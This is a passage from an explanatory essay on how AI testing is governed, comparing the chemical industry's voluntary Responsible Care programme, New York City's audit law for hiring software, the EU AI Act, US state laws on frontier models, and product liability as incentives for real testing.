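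King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A facility's score was

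relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

This allowed them to compare a large paint factory with other large paint factories instead of with a small maker of industrial gases.

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members of the programme. After accounting for this and for differences such as company size, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time. That method is less affected by lasting differences between companies, but its estimate of the programme's effect depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

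The slower improvement may have other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme might also have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing the two groups would hide part of its benefit. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign joining made companies improve faster, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

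The study doesn't compare voluntary rules with binding ones, because members and non-members had to obey the same laws. It does show why self-assessment is poor evidence of improvement. The study was possible only because a law required companies to report their emissions. King and Lenox contrast the programme with a voluntary body in the nuclear power industry, which twice gave its own assessments to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes depend on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties who check compliance. The chemical industry replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside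 verification.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has had a binding rule on testing AI since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must check the tool for race and gender bias, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and only 267 had open jobs in the city at the time. Of those 267, 14 (5%) had published an audit.

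The true rate of compliance could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 employers used tools covered by the law, to 100%, if only the 14 that published audits did. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that the law didn't apply or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues therefore call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

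The law also led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Counting audits misses this effect, which protects applicants from biased tools but doesn't lead anyone to test them.

Enforcement depended on complaints, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. This works poorly because applicants who haven't been told about a tool don't know they have anything to complain about. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 calling the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's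 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has since agreed to most of the recommended changes (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

Even with perfect compliance, the audits would reveal only differences in how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 and look fair, but it would be useless for finding good employees. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool in very different ways.

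### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act covers far more than bias. It requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. The list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, but the Act sets no maximum rate of missed emergencies. For most uses on the list, the developer checks its own compliance. A developer can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt, which could lead to the same kind of disagreement as in New York City.

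These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

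American states have focused on the largest models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

| Law | Testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Before release, against thresholds set in advance | Normally within 15 days, sooner for deaths |
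| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, including attempts to make the model fail | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers publish their safety protocols | Within 72 hours |

Illinois' SB 315 adds a legal requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. Six companies promised outside checks of this kind in the White House accord.

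California's law makes it harder for large AI developers to break their promises quietly. A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. However, the company writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The law applies in full only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that considers only the fine may find it cheaper to pay than to delay a release, although the damage to its reputation from a public lawsuit could be much worse than the fine.

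It is still unknown whether any of these laws improve testing. Westerstrand (2025), in *Fairness in AI systems development*, found no conclusive evidence that the AI Act achieves its main goal of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, which is unsurprising because most of the Act's duties had not started. New frameworks and reports will be easy to count, but their number could increase without any change in what engineers test.

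### Voluntary documents with legal consequences

Many rules combine voluntary and binding parts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. This gives companies a practical reason to sign, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

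Technical standards can work in the same way. If the EU formally adopts a standard for the AI Act, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The ISO/IEC documents on testing don't have this effect unless the EU adopts them for the Act. With a good standard, developers would know how to test and inspectors would know what to look for. But the people who write the standard make decisions that legislators left open, such as how many test cases are enough. Companies that can afford to send experts to the meetings have more influence over the result.

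Governments can also make testing a condition of doing business with them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI with a significant effect on people's rights or safety before using it, and to monitor it afterwards. A supplier who wants the contract then has to provide the evidence. NHTSA notes that some states may consider a company's voluntary self-assessment when they decide whether to let it test cars on their roads, so that document could determine whether the company gets a permit. How demanding these conditions are depends on the officials who read the evidence, and the conditions don't apply to a free chatbot that people use at home.

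Liability gives developers a reason to test even where no rule specifies how. If a company has to compensate people its product injures, preventing injuries saves it money. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and lowers the chance of a $5 million claim from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is 3% of $5 million, or $150,000, which is more than the test costs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove that the developer was careless. Member states had to put it into national law by December 2026.

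Liability is weaker protection against failures that nobody anticipated. Member states can let a company escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue that no known test would have found a language model's strange failure. The argument should fail if open-ended red-teaming would have found the failure, but a court would need experts to decide that. People also rarely sue over small harms, such as an unnecessary visit to a doctor, even when a product causes thousands of them.

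Test records can also count against a company in court. If a developer documents a doubt about its triage assistant and releases the product anyway, a future claimant could use that record as evidence. The developer's lawyers may therefore prefer engineers to write less down, whereas an assurance case needs them to write more. The directive partly counters this by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence and letting them presume a defect if it refuses.

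### Is it too early for binding rules?

Opponents of early regulation argue that methods for testing AI are too immature to write into law. In the asthma experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in every run when it had to answer with a letter and right in every run when it could write freely. If a law set a limit on missed emergencies, the same model could fail with one answer format and pass with the other. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

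*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), supports part of this argument. They built software that carries out the audits New York City requires, so they have a commercial interest in such rules. They still identified problems with the law's choice of measures, the groups of people it covers and the reliability of the data.

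A related objection is that fixed requirements reward paperwork. When inspectors look for a document, companies produce one, and the engineers who write it have less time to explore the system. Strict regulation can also make developers think less for themselves, as it did for the medical software team that Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed. And companies can prepare for a known test instead of making the product safer, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

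Regulators don't have to wait for perfect tests before requiring incident reports. A crash is easy to recognise even if nobody knows how to prove that a car is safe. The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise depends mainly on the harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Developers therefore have to report a failure that causes such harm even if nobody anticipated it. But they can report it only after the harm has happened and they have found out about it. A rule that also covered near misses would give earlier warnings, but companies and officials would disagree more often about what to report.

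Early rules can also help testing methods mature. King and Lenox were able to compare thousands of factories because they had government emissions records. If every developer of a triage system had to publish its test questions and results, researchers could learn which tests best predicted real injuries. Under voluntary guidance, the companies with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them.

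Requirements that turn out badly can be revised. NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times. The order originally required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day, but NHTSA extended the deadline to five days because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days. This and other changes reduced the estimated work for companies from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. A regulator can usually change an order faster than a parliament can change a law, so it helps if the law states the duty and leaves the test methods to rules that the regulator can update.

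The objection about paperwork is harder to answer, because inspectors can check a document more easily than they can judge the quality of testing. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, discuss Responsible Care alongside a binding section of the American Clean Air Act. Responsible Care required companies to assess accident risks and write emergency plans, but did not prescribe technologies or a level of performance. A law that works this way suits a field where nobody knows the best method, but a company can comply with a carelessly written plan. To make that harder, inspectors could rerun a sample of the tests or trigger the fallback without warning. They could also give independent testers 100 hours with a system and no list of risks, then compare the testers' findings with the developer's report.
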